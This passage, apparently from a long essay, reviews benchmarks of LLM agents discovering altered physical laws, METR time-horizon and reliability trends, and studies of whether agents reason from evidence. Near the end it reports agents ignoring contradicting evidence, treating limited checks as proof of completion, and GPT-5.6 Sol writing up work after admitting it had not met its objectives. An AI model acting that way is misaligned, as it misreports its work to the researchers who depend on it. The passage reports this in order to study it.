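| Medium: G′·(m₁·m₂)²/r^1.5 | × 4 | × 0.35 |
| Hard: G′·(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | × 2.25 | × 0.35 |

In the hard version, an agent that sees the force grow by a factor of 2.25 when m₁ doubles could easily conclude that the force grows as m₁^1.17, since 2^1.17 is about 2.25. Doubling m₁ a second time would then multiply the force by 2.25 again. The true law gives 25/9, or about 2.78, so one more measurement exposes the mistake.

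Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent sets the inputs and reads off the result. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system. In the speed of sound tasks, for example, the agent chooses a gas, its temperature and the distance to a wall, but it can only read how long an echo takes to return. It can use the fact that the sound travels to the wall and back to work out the speed. Doubling the absolute temperature cuts the echo time to 71% of its original value under the real law, and to 50% under one altered version.

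### What makes an altered law hard to find

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and gave each up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements per round. An answer counted as correct if it had the right mathematical form, even if its constants were wrong. GPT-5 found 75.9% of the laws and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.4%. The three models that don't reason at length before answering all scored below 10%.

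GPT-5's results show which kind of difficulty hurt it most.

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law by itself | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Inside a simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Inside a complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

GPT-5 did almost as well on the strangest versions of a law as on the mildest when the law was tested by itself. It struggled when it had to work out a strange law through other equations.

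The eight models that reason at length found between 74% and 97% of the easy laws in the simplest setting, which suggests that knowing the real law was not their main obstacle. Easy laws differ from the original in only one or two places, so if it were, the models would probably have often given the original instead. Some of these models did much worse as the changes accumulated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 93.1% on easy laws to 40.3% on hard ones. But each change also makes the equation more complicated, so these scores can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of complexity.

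Two further experiments suggest that models can produce a formula that fits the data but isn't the correct law. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to GPT-5-mini's measurements, it recovered 12% to 16% fewer laws. As they increased the noise, it recovered even fewer, but its predictions stayed about as accurate.

The other experiment let the models write and run code. GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, probably because code handled arithmetic that the model did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Stronger models tended to use code to fit curves, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models stopped looking for a better idea once they found a good fit. Phrases such as "what if" became rarer in Gemini's reasoning after it gained access to code, though Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as only suggestive.

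### Taking the background away

A designer can also leave the law alone and hide what it is about. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, turned 97 physics problems into simulations that an agent can experiment on, with a limited number of experiments. They control how much the agent knows at the start:

- At level 1, it gets a full description of the physical situation.
- At level 2, it loses that description but still learns what each variable means.
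- At level 3, it sees only the usual names of the variables, such as m for mass.
- At level 4, even the names are gone, and mass might become var_1.

The problems also include quantities that have no effect on the answer, so the agent has to find out which variables matter. An agent given a full description of a pendulum can recall the formula, but at level 4 it has to vary each number and observe the result, even though the physics is the same.

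The same method would cleanly test whether background knowledge hinders an agent. The agent could investigate an altered law of gravity twice, once with the variables named mass and distance and once with them named var_1 and var_2. If it did better with the anonymous names, the familiar ones must have misled it. The laws in *PhysGym* are unaltered, so background knowledge should mostly help there.

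### What a model remembers and what it finds

Another approach is to measure what models remember before testing them. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from research papers in six disciplines. They gave 14 models the names of each problem's input and output variables, without any data, and asked each model five times for the best published formula. A model counted as remembering the formula if at least three of its answers matched it. All 14 models remembered 11 of the formulas, and no model remembered any of another 46.

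They then hid an altered version of each formula in a simulator. For example, they might add a term for the energy lost as seismic waves travel to a published law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. They modelled the noise on real data. The agent started with no observations and could run up to ten batches of experiments.

GPT-6 found the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, more than any other model, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Memory helped agents recover the published part of the formula. Averaged over all models, they did so in 92% of the problems whose formula every model remembered and in 61% of those whose formula no model remembered. But they found the complete altered law about equally often in both groups, in 12% to 13% of problems. With the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models found the published part and none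 found the complete altered law.

Familiarity made no difference to the final success rate, which seems to count against the idea that familiar laws hold models back. But it did help agents find the published part of the formula. Of the runs that found that part, about 14% went on to find the rest when the formula was familiar, compared with about 20% when it was unfamiliar. Some agents may have stopped once they recognised a famous formula. The gap could also arise because mainly the stronger models recovered the unfamiliar formulas, and those models are also better at finding extra terms. With only 11 familiar formulas, the evidence for either explanation is thin.

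Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data and asked them to improve on the published formulas. The models beat the best published formula in 36% of the problems where none of them had memorized it, and in 12% of those where all of them had. In the second group, they most often equalled it. The models may have searched less when they had memorized the answer, but scientists are also likely to have already refined a formula that every model has memorized.

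Models don't always pick the best formula they have produced either. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five formulas it had produced in separate runs, 60% of the time it rejected one that was better than its choice on accuracy or scientific soundness and no worse on the other. Within a single run, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 submitted formulas that fitted almost as well as the best they had tried, so this problem may be shrinking.

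### The same world with and without the change

Unlike the results above, SciGame, published in October 2026 by Zhao and colleagues, compares altered laws directly with the originals under identical conditions. It uses 20 historical laws that any physics student might know and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training data ends. Each law comes in an original and an altered version, and the agent can control and measure the same variables in both.

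The historical laws change in three ways at once. For example, a real pendulum's period depends on its length but not its mass. In the altered version, the period also depends on mass, an extra exponent of 1.2 applies to the whole relation, and another factor makes the effect of length depend on mass.

The recent laws usually change less. Most of the alterations stretch an input unevenly but keep the ends of its range fixed. One law gives the temperature at which davemaoite, a mineral deep inside the Earth, changes its crystal structure:

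T = 533 + 2.4P

Here T is in kelvin and the pressure P runs from 36 to 124 gigapascals (GPa). The altered version replaces P with 36 + (P − 36)²/88. Both laws give the same temperature at 36 GPa and at 124 GPa, so an agent that measured only at those two pressures would see no difference. At 80 GPa, halfway between, the original gives 725 K and the altered law gives about 672 K.

Zhao and colleagues count success in two ways. The looser criterion concerns prediction. For every hidden input x, the error must satisfy

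|ĝ(x) − g(x)| ≤ a + λ|g(x)|

where g is the true law, ĝ is the agent's formula, and a and λ set the tolerance. The stricter criterion also requires the formula to match the true one exactly.

The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results when it had to find the formula without candidates to choose from. The first number in each cell is the share of episodes in which its predictions were within tolerance, and the second is the share in which it also recovered the exact formula.

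| Laws | No data | Four preset observations | Self-chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 56.7% / 36.7% | 100% / 66.7% | 100% / 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 1.7% |
| Recent, original | 23.6% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 100% / 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 0% / 0% | 41.7% / 9.7% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

Each historical percentage is based on 60 episodes and each recent one on 72, so the 1.7% represents a single success. The simulators have no random noise, which makes accurate prediction easier than in a laboratory.

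### Whether familiar laws hold models back

Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing a law makes it harder for a model to find an altered version of it. Their main evidence is that no model recovered an altered historical law exactly from four preset observations, while every model recovered at least some of the altered recent laws. When Astra ran its own experiments, it recovered 16.7% of the altered recent laws and 1.7% of the altered historical ones. The models knew the historical laws but not the recent ones, so prior knowledge seems a plausible explanation for the difference.

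But an altered historical law contains three changes, while an altered recent law usually contains one kind of change, so the historical laws would be harder to recover even for an agent that had never heard of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations differ. Four observations are also very few for the altered pendulum, because even an agent that knew the form of the law would need all four to determine the overall scale, the exponents for length and mass, and the strength of the interaction between length and mass.

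Astra's results when it ran its own experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong version of their conclusion. It had the same training and knowledge of pendulums in every condition, but its predictive success on altered historical laws rose from 20% to 95% once it could experiment freely. Enough data overcame any influence the familiar laws had.

The recent laws are a further check, because Astra had no memory of their original forms. Without data, it never stated one of them exactly. With its own experiments, it recovered 19.4% of the originals (14 episodes) and 16.7% of the altered versions (12 episodes). Memory of the original laws cannot explain why both rates are so low.

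That leaves the large gap between Astra's success rates on the original historical laws (63.3%) and their altered versions (1.7%). Recall accounts for much of its success on the original laws, since it stated 36.7% of them exactly without seeing any data. Altering a law removes that help, so part of the gap would exist even if prior knowledge never misled the model. To show that a prior does harm, researchers would need to compare the altered laws with an equally complicated law about which the model has no expectations, such as the altered pendulum with anonymous variables.

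The way strong models fail also suggests that they don't rely too heavily on known laws. According to Zhao and colleagues, powerful models tend to fit polynomials to the data instead of reasoning from physical intuition. A model that describes a pendulum with a polynomial has abandoned the textbook formula, perhaps too completely. A physicist would more likely keep the formula's square root of the length, see how far the data depart from it and look for the cause.

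So prior knowledge of familiar laws may hurt models somewhat, but SciGame doesn't isolate that effect. Its results are better evidence that models struggle to find the exact form of a complicated law, whether or not they know a simpler one.

### When choosing experiments makes things worse

Freedom to experiment didn't help every model. The table shows how often each one predicted altered recent laws within tolerance.

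| Model | Released in 2026 | Four preset observations | Self-chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 36.1% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 29.2% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | July | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | June | 11.1% | 9.7% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | September | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | 30.6% | 5.6% |
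| Qwen3.6 Plus | April | 13.9% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra's scores suggest that the weaker models' failures have an explanation other than badly chosen experiments. Besides counting successes, Zhao and colleagues give each episode a prediction score of 1/(1 + E), where E is the average error in units of the tolerance. A formula that missed by nine times the tolerance on average would score 0.1. When Terra chose its own experiments, it averaged only 0.06 over all 72 episodes, including its four successes, so the other 68 averaged less than 0.04. When it was given preset observations, its unsuccessful episodes averaged at least 0.17.

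Scores that close to zero usually mean that the agent's formula was wildly wrong or that it never submitted a usable one. An agent that chooses its own experiments has more chances to fail this way, because it has to follow SciGame's rules for stating hypotheses and predictions at every step. Terra's written explanations scored 0.815 out of 1, so it seems to have described much of how these worlds work without producing a working formula.

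It is unclear how much of the strong models' gain came from choosing good experiments and how much from running more of them. Zhao and colleagues also tried larger sets of preset observations. Given eight, Astra predicted 65.3% of the altered recent laws within tolerance. When it chose its own experiments, it had solved only 30.6% by the eighth step. This comparison puts the self-chosen experiments at a disadvantage, because an agent that plans to run 20 has no reason to answer after eight. Still, most successes on altered laws took between 9 and 64 experiments, and some of Astra's took more than 256. A fairer test would give Astra as many preset observations as the number of experiments it chose to run.

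The extra work raised the average cost of an Astra episode across all of SciGame's tasks from $0.40 with four preset observations to $4.47 with self-chosen experiments.

### When a different formula predicts just as well

On altered recent laws, Astra's predictions were almost always right and its formula was usually not the true one. How impressive that is depends partly on what the exact-match criterion rejects. In another version of the task, Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a formula containing both laws:

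G = (1 − s)·g + s·g′

Here g is the original law, g′ is the altered version, and the agent only had to find out whether s was 0 or 1. One experiment was nearly always enough. Astra predicted the altered recent laws within tolerance in 95.8% of these episodes, but only 44.4% of its answers counted as exact. Astra already had the right formula, so a criterion that rejects over half its answers must be measuring something besides discovery. But the criterion cannot explain the result for altered historical laws, where Astra's answers were exact in 85% of episodes with the formula supplied and 1.7% without it.

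Some of the recent relations also have no claim to be laws of nature. One describes the force on a blade as it cuts through a starchy fluid:

force ∝ r^0.968 · v^0.72 · h^1.244

In this formula, r describes the blade's edge, v is the blade's speed and h is the depth of the cut. Researchers fitted the exponents to their measurements. A different formula that was equally accurate would be just as good a description, so there is little reason to penalise an agent for finding one.

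A formula's form matters much more outside the range of the data. Suppose the true law is y = sin x and you take measurements only between 0 and 1. The polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 is within 0.0002 of the true value throughout that range, but at x = 6 it gives 34.8, while the true value is −0.28. SciGame tests formulas on new inputs, but only within the range where each law applies. Ji and colleagues set a stricter test in their invented worlds, using conditions beyond any the agent could create.

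Researchers who build these tests disagree about what to reward. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, accept a formula if it matches the true one after algebraic rearrangement, with the constants left free. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores forecasts of the effects of new interventions and doesn't require a particular equation. Wiemann and colleagues require both a good prediction and a good explanation.

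Results on real data give some reason not to judge a formula by its predictions alone. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas for the same problem and checked whether the one that fitted better also satisfied more of the scientific requirements in the literature, such as staying positive or levelling off where it should. It did so 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. When one formula fitted much better than the other, the figure rose to 66.4%. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist, and a researcher who trusted the fit might have searched for a particle or excited state to explain it.

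Astra's explanations of the altered recent laws scored 0.988 out of 1, which suggests that it usually understood how the inputs affected the result even when its formula had the wrong form. But Astra also graded the explanations, and the rubric covered general effects and scaling more than the full equation. *MaD Physics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an older AI system. After taking measurements, the agent had to describe the physical system and write down its law, and it usually got the law wrong.

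Astra's 98.6% is the more useful number for someone who wants to predict one of these systems under ordinary conditions. The 16.7% is a minimum for how often it found a formula that would also hold outside those conditions, since some of the formulas that failed the exact match might hold there too. Testing the submitted formulas beyond their original range would show how many do.

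## Whether unreliability is a passing stage

When Ji and colleagues repeated some of their invented worlds, they saw that an agent that finds a hidden law on one attempt may miss it on the next. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax argues that LLMs will probably become reliable at whatever they now do unreliably, because METR's research shows reliability rising fairly predictably.

The opposing argument is that research is a long chain of steps, so even a small error rate at each step ruins most long inquiries. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls reliability the key problem with generative AI. He says METR's famous chart doesn't address it at all, because the chart's threshold is only a 50% success rate.

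### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

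S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S is the chance of success on a task of length t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve is at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR's professionals know no more about the project than the agent does, so they are comparable to newcomers, such as freelance contractors. Someone already familiar with the code might need much less time.

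### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how far the 50% horizon has moved.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
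| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The first three estimates come from METR (2026), which revised its set of tasks in January. The fourth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from a press summary of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

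The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% only because METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

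ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to test how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only four or five months.

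A model's time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR's first study estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The two horizons had been growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to break this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the tasks METR was using at the time, the model's 50% horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

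The lag didn't last. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. This is good evidence for eggsyntax's view, at least for tasks like METR's and for success rates up to 80%.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but this is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% horizons.

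### If errors came at a constant rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the missing horizons. Suppose that for every minute of work a task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

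S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days without a fatal mistake. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate p: t = h · log₂(1/p). The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of GPT-6 Astra if the reported working week refers to 50% success.

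| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of h | Horizon if h is 40 hours | Doublings until it reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 |

Sceptics can use this table to point out that an agent which completes a week's work half the time can be trusted with barely half an hour of it if you need 99% success. But the 99% horizon is only about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. It would reach a working week in 22 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about three and a half years at the seven months per doubling that Ord used.

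### Where the data depart from the formula

Ord's formula puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which is close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5 it was 0.09. METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, while the formula would have predicted about 93.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant error rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which in terms of h is

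S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, mistakes become less frequent as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was clearly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37. The next table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | LLM agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
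|---|---|---|---|
| h/100 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| h/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Long tasks therefore succeed more often than the constant-rate formula predicts, and short ones less often. This partly weakens the compounding argument, since the chance of success falls more slowly than it would if every extra hour were equally risky. It also makes near-certainty harder to reach. With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 2 minutes. Extending that to a working week would take ten doublings, or about three years at the latest rate.

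This estimate depends on the choice of curve. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". But a factor of 20 is only a little over four doublings, so if the trend continues, the two curves' dates for reaching a given 99% horizon differ by about 16 months.

OpenAI's internal data show the same departure from a constant error rate in real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help. In October, the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The second group takes twice as long, so a constant error rate would predict 0.46², or about 21%. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant error rate would have predicted about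 5% for the longer tasks.

Agents may get better as they go, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. But the pattern could also arise if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are trivial for an agent and half are impossible, so the agent succeeds on 50% of them. If two-hour tasks are the same mixture, it succeeds on 50% of those too, and it looks as if the second hour added no risk of failure. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. He noted that a mixture of people with different abilities could explain the human curve in the same way.

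METR's data suggest that such a mixture is a large part of the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% in every run, it would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64.

### Some worlds fail every time

*DiscoverPhysics*, the set of 22 simulated worlds with hidden laws of motion, allows a similar check on scientific inquiry. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of its attempts. If every attempt in every world had that chance, the share of worlds it passed at least once in five attempts would be

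1 − (1 − 0.264)⁵ = 0.78

The observed share was 50%. The table gives the same comparison for each number of attempts, using the pass rates Wiemann and colleagues report.

| Attempts | Opus 4.7, if all worlds were equally hard | Opus 4.7, observed | GPT-5.5, if all worlds were equally hard | GPT-5.5, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 46% | 37% | 39% | 28% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% | 52% | 31% |
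| 4 | 71% | 47% | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 78% | 50% | 71% | 36% |

These percentages imply that Opus 4.7 passed 29 of its 110 attempts, all in 11 of the worlds, where it succeeded slightly more than half the time. It failed all 55 attempts in the other 11 worlds. If all the worlds were equally hard, the chance of it failing every attempt in 11 or more of them would be only about three in a thousand.

So Opus 4.7 was unreliable in half of the worlds and may have been unable to solve the others. eggsyntax's argument covers only the first group, because it is about tasks that models can already do some of the time. But five failures don't prove inability, because a model with a 20% chance of passing a world would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The observed share was also still rising with the fifth attempt. The scores come from default reasoning settings, and Wiemann and colleagues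 expect that more reasoning effort could raise them.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed on all of k attempts at the same simulated laboratory task, a rate called pass^k. In two chemistry domains, identifying molecules from their spectra and working out which ions a sample contains, pass^k fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts.

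If an agent solves some tasks every time, pass^k levels off at the share of those tasks as the number of attempts grows. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks of about two hours, that level would be around a third. In the two chemistry domains it must have been below 5%, so there were almost no tasks on which a chemist could rely on the agents. All three models in that study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) are old by now, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

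Few developers publish this kind of figure for current models. In one exception, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. If the questions were equally hard, this would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt, which is impressive but still means about one wrong answer in eleven. Answering questions from documents is also much easier to do consistently than designing experiments.

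### When a check is cheap

Unreliability matters less when wrong answers can be caught. Suppose an agent proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts and a program can check each proof. In 300 attempts, the agent has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the failures waste only computing time.

Mathematicians already have such a program in Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its language. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to TheZvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. No person could have read the original, but because Lean checked it, nobody needed to know how often Claude had made mistakes while working on it.

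Most sciences have only imperfect checks. Let p be the chance that an agent's result is right and f the chance that a wrong result passes the check. If right results always pass, the share of accepted results that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

| Chance that a result is right | Check never passes a wrong result | Check passes 1% of wrong results | Check passes 10% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
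| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

If the agent is right 1% of the time and a check catches 99% of its mistakes, about half of the results you accept are wrong. More attempts don't lower that share, because they produce proportionally more wrong results that pass the check. A less reliable agent needs a better check to reach the same accuracy.

Whether errors compound also depends on checks. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and its error rate is constant, it gets each one-hour part right 98.3% of the time. If a check after each part catches nine in ten mistakes, and the agent can correct those, its chance of completing the whole task rises to about 93%. The sceptics' argument about long inquiries is therefore strongest for research in which a mistake can go unnoticed until the end.

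This happens even in small artificial worlds, as when Claude Opus 4.7 mistook an oscillating force in *DiscoverPhysics* for a steady pull and its wrong law kept fitting the new data. Running an agent several times and accepting the most common answer can correct occasional slips, but not mistakes that a model makes every time. In the world with three kinds of particles, all ten runs by the two best models made the same mistake.

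Work inside AI companies has the same problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents appear to have completed a task, the work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Subtle bugs in an experiment's code can waste more time than the few minutes lost to a crash, because they may produce a believable number that colleagues build on for weeks.

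METR's tasks lack much of this danger. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically and that very few punish a single mistake. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with hours on METR's chart. His OpenAI figure is rough because it includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

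### Whether the trend reaches work that is hard to check

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, although the horizons differ greatly between fields. That supports eggsyntax's claim that reliability improves in all areas. But progress may be slower where success can't be checked automatically, because developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works only if successes can be identified and the model succeeds at least occasionally.

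Wiemann and colleagues think this kind of training could improve scores on their worlds, because models pass many more of them in five attempts than in one. They warn that the improvement might not carry over to scientific discovery in general. A model would also learn nothing from worlds it never passes, unless developers rewarded partial progress or the model first learned something useful from easier worlds.

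METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newer models may do better on both, as they have on most tests that once seemed too hard for them. OpenAI's figures show success doubling in seven months on real research tasks of two to four hours, many of which have no simple automatic check. But we can't use METR's trend to predict when a model will first design a useful test, because a time horizon measures how success falls as tasks get longer, and the models had no success on that task.

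## Whether right answers come from scientific reasoning

An agent can give the right answer every time without working it out from evidence, and a test that grades only the answer won't detect this. In their April 2026 study, Ríos-García and colleagues measured how often agents succeed on every attempt and also examined the steps the agents took. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b more than 25,000 times in eight domains, mostly from chemistry and materials science.

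In some of these domains, such as setting up a molecular simulation, the agent only has to carry out a known procedure. In others it has to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or the resistors in a hidden circuit. The best agents scored close to full marks on guided procedures, but none reached 60% on the broadest version of either the ion task or a task to determine a molecule's structure.

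### What the agents did with their evidence

A trace is the full record of an agent's messages, actions and results. Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments to an answer. The model then linked steps that depended on each other, such as a hypothesis and its test. A program searched the links for patterns such as untested claims (hypotheses with no link to a test) and ignored evidence (results that lead to no later step).

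In one run, Sonnet 4.5 tentatively identified its unknown molecule as an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but then guessed structures without using the list.

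| Share of traces in which the agent | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Made an untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68% counts tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* points out, so longer runs are more likely to be included. An agent that overlooks 5% of its results will overlook at least one in 40% of runs with 10 results and in 79% of runs with 30. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to use its tools most, has the highest rate. Agents also ignored evidence in 82% of tasks in the procedural domains, compared with 60% in those that call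 for hypotheses. They did best in the procedural domains, so some of the ignored evidence was probably unimportant.

The 26% is also a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise, so the figure doesn't mean that agents kept refuted beliefs in the other 74%. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved in almost a quarter of their traces, which is more direct evidence of a problem.

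The labelling may exaggerate the problem too. Sonnet 4.5 labelled each trace in short sections and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, but a missing link counts as ignored evidence. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its labels, but they were checking labels and links the model had already produced, so they were more likely to catch wrong ones than missing ones. When a trace became too long for the agent's model to read, the scaffold also cut old results to 100 characters, so an agent may sometimes have been marked as ignoring evidence it could no longer see.

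A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what it computes. Science News describes research by Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the Blocksworld tests, and others. They found that models sometimes write correct steps and then a wrong answer, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly. If so, a model may have weighed an alternative that it never wrote down, but someone reading the trace can't check whether it did.

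Models newer than these three show similar habits. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a study of nine agents on open research problems, examined the records behind 64 submissions. It found that agents treated limited checks as proof that the work was complete, or noted that they had missed a requirement instead of meeting it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its paper even though it had acknowledged that it hadn't met its scientific objectives.

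### Whether the model or the scaffold is responsible

To find out what determines success, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model two sets of questions for every domain, one on the facts it needed and one on the inferences. They estimated each model's ability from the answers with a standard formula from educational testing:

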